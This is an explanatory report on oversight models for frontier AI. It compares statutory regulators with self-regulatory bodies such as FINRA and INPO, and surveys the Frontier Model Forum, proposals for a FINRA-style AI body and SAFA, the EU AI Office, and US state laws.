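# Statutory regulator or self-regulatory organisation: two models of AI safety oversight

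## What a statutory regulator and a self-regulatory organisation are

AI safety oversight means checking that companies do not build or release AI systems that could cause serious harm, and stepping in when they might. Two kinds of body do similar work in other industries. A statutory regulator is a public body created by legislation, with legal power to make or apply rules, inspect firms and punish them. One example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that sets rules for firms in the industry that funds and at least partly governs it, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms.

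For AI, the argument is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a law. Legislators have since used computing power as a stand-in. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). Deploying such a model can mean releasing it to the public or using it inside the company that built it.

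### The range of designs

The statutory regulator and the SRO are the ends of a range, and most real bodies fall between them. The voluntary industry body, at one end, is an SRO with no legal force, which firms may join, ignore or leave. A supervised SRO is also private, but the law makes membership compulsory and a government agency, the supervisor, can review its rules and penalties. Under delegated certification, a statutory regulator keeps the legal power but lets manufacturers' own staff certify that their employers' products meet the rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft makers. At the other end, a statutory regulator writes the rules and uses its own inspectors to check compliance.

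Where a body falls on this range depends on whether firms must join, what gives its rules force, who pays for it, who governs it, and who can halt a product. The table compares five US bodies on these points, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry runs for itself.

| Body | Must firms join? | What gives its rules force? | Who pays? | Who governs? | Who can halt a product? |
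|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Members' agreement | Member firms | Members' representatives | The developer alone |
| INPO | No law requires it, but every nuclear operator belongs | Pressure from other members | Member firms | Senior executives of member firms | The plant's owner, or the NRC |
| FINRA | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Federal law, with review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Mainly member firms | A board with a public majority | FINRA or the SEC, by suspending the firm |
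| FAA | Makers and airlines need its certificates | Federal law | Air travel taxes and general federal funds | An administrator whom the president appoints | The FAA, by grounding aircraft |
| NRC | Operators need its licence | Federal law | Mostly the firms it licenses | Five commissioners whom the president appoints | The NRC, by ordering a shutdown |

How a body is funded is a poor guide to which model it fits. The NRC is as public as any regulator in the table, but it recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees, much as FINRA does. The bodies differ more clearly in their legal force.

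FINRA is a private body with such force. Its *2026 Industry Snapshot* describes it as responsible under federal law for supervising its members, yet "not part of the government". A registration rule compels brokers to join. Under the statute, as published on the federal site GovInfo, a broker's registration with the SEC takes effect only once the broker has joined a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. (A broker that trades only on one exchange may join that exchange instead.) The U.S. Code also requires the association to discipline members who break the rules, with penalties that include fines, suspension and expulsion, and to give members fair representation in choosing its directors. Public governors nonetheless hold the majority on the board, and the SEC reviews and approves the rules, according to FINRA's summary of its governance (2024). About 3,200 firms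 belong, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

In US nuclear power, an industry body, INPO, and a statutory regulator, the NRC, oversee the same plants. Utilities set up INPO after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. A presidential commission had found that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough, and had urged the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO was meant to add to the NRC's work, not replace it, according to a 1991 account by the congressional auditor GAO. INPO says every organisation licensed to build or run a US commercial reactor has kept up its membership. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is one official's judgement, but it suggests that the body with legal force is not always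 the one that inspects most closely.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier AI already has a voluntary industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. They do not include binding rules, inspection or discipline. Member fees fund the Forum, and it does not lobby.

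The Frontier Model Forum's board had six members at the end of 2025, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Four held policy or public-affairs posts, and nobody represented the public. The Forum's revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million. FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms rather than a handful, had operating revenue of about $1.66 billion in 2025.

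The Forum has produced guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities, on safeguards and on third-party assessment. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards). This is real cooperation between competitors, but because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't easily judge how complete it is.

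The Forum cannot halt a product itself, but it requires applicants to show that they have safety review processes which "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment" (Frontier Model Forum, *Membership*). The company runs the review and makes the decision. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" that lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Thomas also notes that Elon Musk's xAI is the only major frontier developer that is not a member.

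### One safety rule under four designs

Suppose a rule required developers to test, before releasing a model to the public, whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If the model scores above a set threshold, the developer must hold it back until added safeguards bring the score down.

In a voluntary industry body, experts from the member companies draft the rule and publish it as good practice. Each company runs the test on its own model and decides how much of the result to disclose. A company that releases a model above the threshold has broken a promise but not the law, unless it has misled customers or investors. The other members can protest or, at most, expel it. Because changes need only the members' consent, they can revise the rule quickly and can loosen the threshold as easily as tighten it.

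A supervised SRO starts in much the same way, with company staff on the drafting committee, but the draft then goes to the supervisor and out for public comment. Under Thomas's proposal for AI, approval would take months. Smaller changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, but the supervisor could suspend them within a set period. FINRA has a similar process, with a 60-day window for minor changes. The SRO checks the developer's results before release. If the developer releases the model without finishing the process, the SRO can fine it and suspend the model, and a supervisor with enforcement powers could sue if the SRO did nothing. A developer that objects can appeal within the SRO, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court, as brokers can. The supervisor also needs final authority over the SRO because the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation bars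 private bodies from exercising US government power without sufficient government control.

With delegated certification, the threshold is a government rule from the start, but the developer's own employees run the test and sign the certificate, with the regulator's authorisation to act for it. The regulator audits their work and looks at some cases itself. If it finds a false certificate, it can penalise the company and withdraw the authorisation. The regulator doesn't have to match the company's workforce, but it has to rely on people paid by the firm that wants to release the model.

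A statutory regulator that does its own checking needs a law giving it authority over such models. It then drafts the rule, takes public comments and issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. Its inspectors run the test or demand the records. Once the rule is in force, releasing a model above the threshold is illegal, and the regulator can seek fines. The statute determines whether it can also stop the release. Some statutes allow a pause order, a legally binding instruction to delay, suspend or withdraw a product until a safety concern is resolved. Others require pre-market approval, so a product cannot go on sale until the regulator agrees. When the test goes out of date, the regulator generally has to repeat the rule-making process, which in the United States can take years.

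### What makes AI hard to oversee

Thomas, who argues for a supervised SRO, lists four difficulties that any overseer of frontier AI would face. The list suits his case, but other writers describe much the same problems.

One is information asymmetry, meaning that the firm knows more about its own product than its overseer does. Details of training data, training methods and safety tests are either trade secrets or know-how that only insiders have. Outside evaluators see a model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Most of the people able to test a model properly work in the private sector. Advocates of an SRO answer that it can borrow company staff and pay market wages. INPO already borrows staff, with about 60 people on loan from the industry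 in addition to its own 300, according to Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. Advocates of a statutory regulator would use legal powers instead, and Anderljung and colleagues proposed compulsory registration and reporting along with protection for whistleblowers.

Neither answer fully solves the problem, because the developer may not know what its model can do either. Anderljung and colleagues stressed that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. According to a Council on Foreign Relations publication, there is also no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, and a system may change soon after it is certified. An overseer with full access would still have to work out what to measure.

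The technology also changes faster than rules do. In Thomas's example, a framework written for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, the next major version. Supporters of SROs consider speed their strongest argument, and FINRA lists it among the advantages of self-regulation. But that speed comes largely from the procedure for changing rules. A legislature could in principle give a public agency a fast track for technical updates, and an SRO would be slow if its supervisor insisted on full review of every change.

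A developer that spends longer on testing releases later and may lose customers and investors to a rival that did not wait. Thomas points to Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee covering new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A voluntary body can do little about this pressure, because the firm most inclined to cut corners can stay outside, and competitors who agree to delay products may breach antitrust law. Thomas argues that compulsory membership solves the problem because every developer then meets the same standard. He is right about compulsion, but a statutory regulator's rules also bind every developer, so this is not a special advantage of an SRO.

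Finally, some of the harm people fear from frontier AI could not be undone or compensated. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and a company that had caused a catastrophe would probably be unable to pay for it. Thomas concludes that oversight has to happen before release, through testing and some means of stopping a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar view by a different argument. They considered licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, and judged self-regulation a useful first step that was unlikely to be enough.

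Scarce knowledge and fast change are reasons to involve the companies in oversight, while competition and irreversible harm are reasons to give somebody legal power over them. Supporters of a supervised SRO like it because it promises both. Those who prefer a statutory regulator doubt that a body funded and staffed by the industry will use its power against the industry. Their worry is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. Defenders of voluntary arrangements mainly stress that knowledge is scarce outside the companies. President Trump, explaining his preference for self-policing in September 2026, said that the models were very complex and that it was hard for outsiders to "get into" them, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

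### The position in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute or regulator for frontier AI safety. Six companies have signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which has no enforcement mechanism, and members of Congress have proposed bills to create a federal regulator, but none has become law. California and New York have their own frontier AI laws. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the three companies plan a standards body modelled on FINRA but without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that work on such a body was under way, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Without a supervisor or compulsory membership, such a body would be voluntary, even if it copied FINRA's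 rules. The European Union is much closer to the statutory model. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces them, although private standards bodies with heavy industry representation write much of the technical detail.

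## Self-regulatory bodies proposed for frontier AI

In mid-2026, most people who wanted an industry body to oversee frontier AI also wanted a government agency to supervise that body. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body with no government role.

An SRO offered Anthropic and OpenAI more predictable rules and a role in writing them, which was part of its appeal. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting.

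### A supervised SRO in detail

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, set out the fullest design in two articles for the legal site Lawfare. In April Thomas proposed making the Frontier Model Forum the self-regulatory organisation, with a board seat for every member firm and fees from the developers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published in July, replaced those features with elected industry seats, a majority of independent governors and a levy on computing providers, each of which would reduce the influence of any one developer.

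**Membership.** Any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join the SRO. In July, only a handful of models on the market met this threshold. Training compute measures a model's scale, not its capability, so the supervisor would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. The SRO could advise on the threshold but not set it, because existing members would gain by setting it to suit themselves. Thomas would also allow case-by-case designation of companies that plainly arrange their affairs to avoid membership.

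Under Thomas's proposal, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote or sit on the board. He argues that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological testing requires, and that Congress would never let a Chinese firm vote on rules for the US market. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer a foreign closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the trained parameters private, until the SRO had certified the US version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would come under the supervisor instead. It would keep a registry of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and a company deploying one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get hold of an unapproved model, but he expects the rules to work better for businesses,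 which account for most use.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three seats. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Member developers would elect the industry governors. A nominating committee would propose a candidate for each independent seat, who would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the result. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

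The double majority should produce independents whom the companies respect. But it would also let the industry governors, voting together, block any independent they disliked, which would weaken the independent majority that the rest of the design protects.

A government agency would supervise the SRO. It would approve each rule or send it back, approve the budget, hear appeals, and examine and punish the SRO itself. It could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. For this power, Thomas combines two existing arrangements. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard, but it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate one. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the SROs it supervises. Without the threat of the agency writing its own rules, he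 argues, an SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

The July article has the supervisor approve all new rules, on the ground that the private nondelegation doctrine requires it. This is hard to reconcile with the April article's fast track for minor technical updates. If the approval requirement covers routine updates to a test, the SRO loses some of the speed that is the main argument for it.

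Thomas finds a drawback in every agency that might do the supervising. The SEC has more experience with SROs than any other agency but lacks the expertise and clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A new agency, which he preferred in April, could take years to set up. He settles on building up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models. Its testing work would move out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, and become the core of the new supervisor.

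Thomas gives up on finding an agency that is independent of the president, because since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The president could not dismiss the SRO's board, which Thomas counts as an advantage over a public regulator. The advantage is only partial, because an agency answering to the president would still control the SRO's rules and budget. To limit interference, he would confine the agency's edits to listed subjects, require public comment and stated reasons, and let courts review disputes.

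**Enforcement.** SRO staff would audit developers at every stage, from the selection of training data to monitoring after deployment. Models, including those meant only for internal use, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. If a developer contested a finding, it and the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal rulings would be rare, and developers could appeal them much as brokers do.

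The SRO and the supervisor could both enforce the rules, but Thomas expects them to divide the work because their budgets are limited. The SRO would conduct examinations and impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would save its resources for major violations that called for heavy fines or suspending a model already in use. In April he had proposed that the SRO take the lead on suspensions, but the later version leaves the hardest decisions to the government.

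An SRO might go easy on the firms that belong to it. Thomas answers that members want their rivals scrutinised, since any rule burdens some firms more than others. That is plausible, but a dozen companies that deal with each other constantly might also find it convenient to leave each other alone. Under his proposal, the statute would also oblige the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglect or act directly against a developer.

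A levy on computing providers would fund the self-regulatory body, and the providers would pass the cost on to their customers. Foreign and open-weight models running on US infrastructure would therefore contribute, and no single developer could use its fees as leverage. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of spending on computing. The companies paying the levy would not be fully separate from the developers, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and also develop models.

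The SRO would pay engineers roughly $1 million a year. Companies would lend it staff to help draft rules, and each would name safety officers to a joint committee with direct access to the board. The SRO could license these officers, which would make them personally accountable for the safety evaluations they signed off on and give them a credential that other employers would recognise.

**Legal force and status.** The plan needs an act of Congress to make membership compulsory, give the rules legal effect, exempt safety coordination from antitrust law and turn CAISI into a supervisor. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers could write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could make compliance a condition of its contracts.

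### FARO, the Hassabis essay and the Bessent plan

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for federal AI governance in June 2026. According to Thomas, Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure and called the body a FARO. The FARO's rules would cover foreign models. In the long run, Google favours reciprocity, under which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. Anthropic and OpenAI contributed parts of a design. Anthropic proposed a combination of financial measures to decide which firms to cover, and OpenAI wanted to build on CAISI's expertise.

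Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed in July with a personal essay calling for a US standards body, under federal supervision, to test the most powerful models before their public release. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would work with government agencies and the US national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need world-class staff and a great deal of computing power (quoted in The Straits Times). He told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the plan.

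Hassabis and Thomas disagree about who should sit on the board. Hassabis has in mind winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Thomas would leave the testing to staff and have the board approve rules and settle disputes, so he wants people with judgement and political skill who are used to challenging management. Thomas's board suits a body that has to discipline powerful companies, but an expert panel would be better if the body's main job were to judge whether a model is dangerous.

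The third plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, was for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, Claims Journal reported in July. It would give a larger role in setting safety standards to both AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks. At the time, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not made clear who would pay for the body, what tests it would require or what the SEC would do. The report's anonymous sources compared the body to FINRA but also described it as an agency, so it may not have been an SRO.

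These plans include little detail on enforcement. Thomas finds rough agreement that models should meet a standard before deployment, but says the proposals do not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point in July, arguing that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on design choices that were still undecided.

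### How an unsupervised body took their place

The White House drafted an executive order on a body with federal oversight, but the order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Li (李) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia openly opposed the order. According to Li, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Congress was also moving slowly, with elections due in November.

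Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to set up the body without government oversight. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, as do the accounts of the stalled order.

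SAFA would have four main tasks, by Li's account:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group has not settled whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI does some of this testing now, but some members doubt it has the resources to keep up, and nobody has decided how the two bodies would divide it.

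Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Thomas would keep this decision away from the industry, because companies already in it have an interest in where the threshold is set.

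The candidates under discussion for senior posts suggest that the founders want political influence as well as technical credibility. Li lists Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

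The founders have not said what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards. According to the September reports, SAFA would launch in late 2026 or early 2027, and no news of a launch had appeared by early December.

| | Thomas's plan (July) | Hassabis's plan | Bessent's plan | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above 10^26 operations | Would cover the most powerful models, including foreign ones | Unclear | Undecided |
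| Governance | Independent majority, with elected industry seats | Independent technical experts | Reports to the SEC | Undecided |
| Funding | Levy on computing providers | Mostly industry | Unclear | Not reported |
| Tasks | Rules, tests, audits and lighter sanctions | Testing before public release | Vetting models for safety | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Legal force | Statute, with a government supervisor | Federal supervision | Unclear | None |
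| Status | Needs legislation | Proposal | Under White House review in July 2026 | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, five days after the news about SAFA, the White House announced the six-company Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is a set of promises rather than an oversight body. The White House presented the promises as "morally binding", but the pact has no penalty for breaking them, so a signatory that did would risk only embarrassment.

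Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Joint Commitment leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection is also relevant to SAFA. If SAFA turns voluntary commitments into working standards, it could make the pact's promises more precise, but the companies would still be interpreting their own promises.

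### Objections and replies

Critics of self-regulation often raise the same problem that supporters of a supervised SRO want to solve. An earlier Brookings essay, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, called for enforceable safety standards for every company and warned that without them some firms would cut corners and leave society with the consequences. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* stresses the need to make AI companies consider the public interest in their decisions. These are strong objections to SAFA and the Joint Commitment, which a company can decline to join, but much weaker objections to Thomas's design, in which membership is compulsory and a public agency can overrule the SRO.

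An essay in City Journal defends purely voluntary arrangements on practical grounds, arguing that self-regulation offers "the best prospect for sensible measures". It cites an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI. The stalled executive order partly supports this argument. Political deadlock is a reason to start with a voluntary body, but it does not justify leaving that body permanently without a supervisor.

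In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Graham Steele (2026) uses the history of finance to argue that a self-regulatory organisation could have a narrow role in AI regulation but could never be the whole of it. He also warns against a system that locks in a few established companies at the public's expense.

Steele and Thomas disagree less than they appear to. In April Thomas limited the SRO to catastrophic risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own, and left matters such as job losses and copyright to others. Their disagreement is about who goes first. Steele wants democratic oversight to take the lead, whereas Thomas has the industry write the first draft and the government correct it.

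Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agrees AI needs guardrails but questions who should help write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". SAFA is the obvious target of this criticism, since three competitors would found it and it would then decide whose models to assess. A supervisor would help by controlling the threshold and taking public comments on the rules. Yet Thomas's plan would do little for Cohere, which as a foreign company would have to obey the SRO's rules in the US market without a vote, even though the reasons for excluding foreign firms mostly concern China. Thomas answers the wider worry about new entrants by arguing that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so compliance costs would add little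 to the barrier.

Capture is a danger for every SRO and, according to Thomas, for every regulator. Technology companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying, which he would replace with a formal process that outsiders can see. An AI SRO would have perhaps a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical broker, but the public and the supervisor would find them easier to watch than FINRA's thousands of members.

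Thomas treats FINRA's scandals as lessons for a new body. After the "odd-eighths" affair of 1994, a scandal over how Nasdaq dealers quoted prices, the SEC took enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor in 1996 and required a public majority on its board. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority instead, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). If the SEC agrees, FINRA, the standard model for an AI SRO, will lose the feature that Thomas calls a primary defence against capture. Congress could guard against a similar change at an AI SRO by writing the independent majority into the statute, so that a sympathetic supervisor could not waive it.

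An SRO may not be necessary, because Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same advantages: market salaries, industry funding, faster rule-making and company experts on its committees. Thomas grants this, but says that Congress has never given these features to a direct regulator and has repeatedly given them to SROs. His claim is stronger for the features as a group than for each one separately, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the firms it licenses. The claim is also based on what Congress has done in the past, and Congress would have to pass a new law to create either kind of body.

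Thomas thinks an SRO has the better chance of passing because it would offer innovation advocates a federal law that overrides state AI rules and offer safety advocates enforceable rules. SAFA might help that bargain by becoming the ready-made body that a later statute recognises, much as he once suggested for the Frontier Model Forum. SAFA's founders would then have an advantage, because Thomas expects the norms set by early participants to survive after legislation is passed. But SAFA might also weaken the case for a statute by letting the companies point to their own standards.

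## Government regulators for frontier AI, in force and proposed

The European Union has a public regulator for frontier developers. The United States has none at the federal level, but members of Congress have proposed three rival versions, two of them in the first week of December 2026.

### The EU's AI Office

Under the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, the European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, across the EU. It does so through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

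Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has this risk if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

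The Act does not specify how much testing or risk reduction is enough. A code of practice supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can rely on it to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework stating how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. The framework must cover at least cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each new model, the developer sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time of release, with its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also report serious incidents quickly, and within two days if a model has contributed to a major disruption of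 critical infrastructure. The developer proposes the standard for its own model, as it would in a voluntary body, but a public authority sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show its compliance another way.

The Commission can demand documents and other information from any of these companies. If what they provide is inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission can also fine a developer and order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

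These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. During that year the AI Office relied on cooperation with the companies that had signed the code. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to show how hard the Commission will press a reluctant developer, so any judgement of the EU's model has to rest mostly on its design. One limit is that the duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories falls largely outside them.

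### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and creates no new agency.

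SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

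Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the EU's rules mostly leave out. The public will see the incident reports only as anonymised annual summaries.

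A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law, and the state attorney general can sue. This makes otherwise voluntary commitments legally enforceable. But the developer still writes the framework and no official has to approve it, so a company can comply by setting itself a low standard and meeting it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely, with similar frameworks and reports, but gave developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They also created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which will receive the reports and can make rules. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs. The office is the closest of the American bodies now in law to a statutory regulator for frontier AI, although it will not license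 models.

Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS calls much the same approach an emerging consensus. CSIS also traces how far politics has moved since 2023, when OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models.

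### Government bodies that test models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute employ specialists who test whether frontier models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get round the models' safeguards. In 2024 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they depend on agreements with developers for early access to closed models.

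Neither CAISI nor the British institute was created by statute. The Biden administration set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and role in 2025. A later secretary could change it again. A House Science Committee (2026) text from June would legally require the Commerce Department to establish a similar centre, with "Security" replacing "Standards" in its name. The British government created its institute in 2023 as part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

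A testing body measures a model, while a regulator also decides what result is acceptable and can act against a company that falls short. If CAISI finds that a model gives useful help to someone trying to build a bomb, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but it has no legal power of its own to require a change.

In practice the distinction is less clear, because other parts of the government do have powers, such as the export controls that affected Anthropic in June 2026. An executive order that month provided for voluntary federal reviews of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has more recently given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They describe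 the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before release. If so, American companies already face something like a regulator, but without published standards or a settled way to appeal.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework in which CAISI would have to test models but could not block their release. It concluded that the testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

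### Three federal proposals

The oldest of the three proposals began as a draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, rated the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

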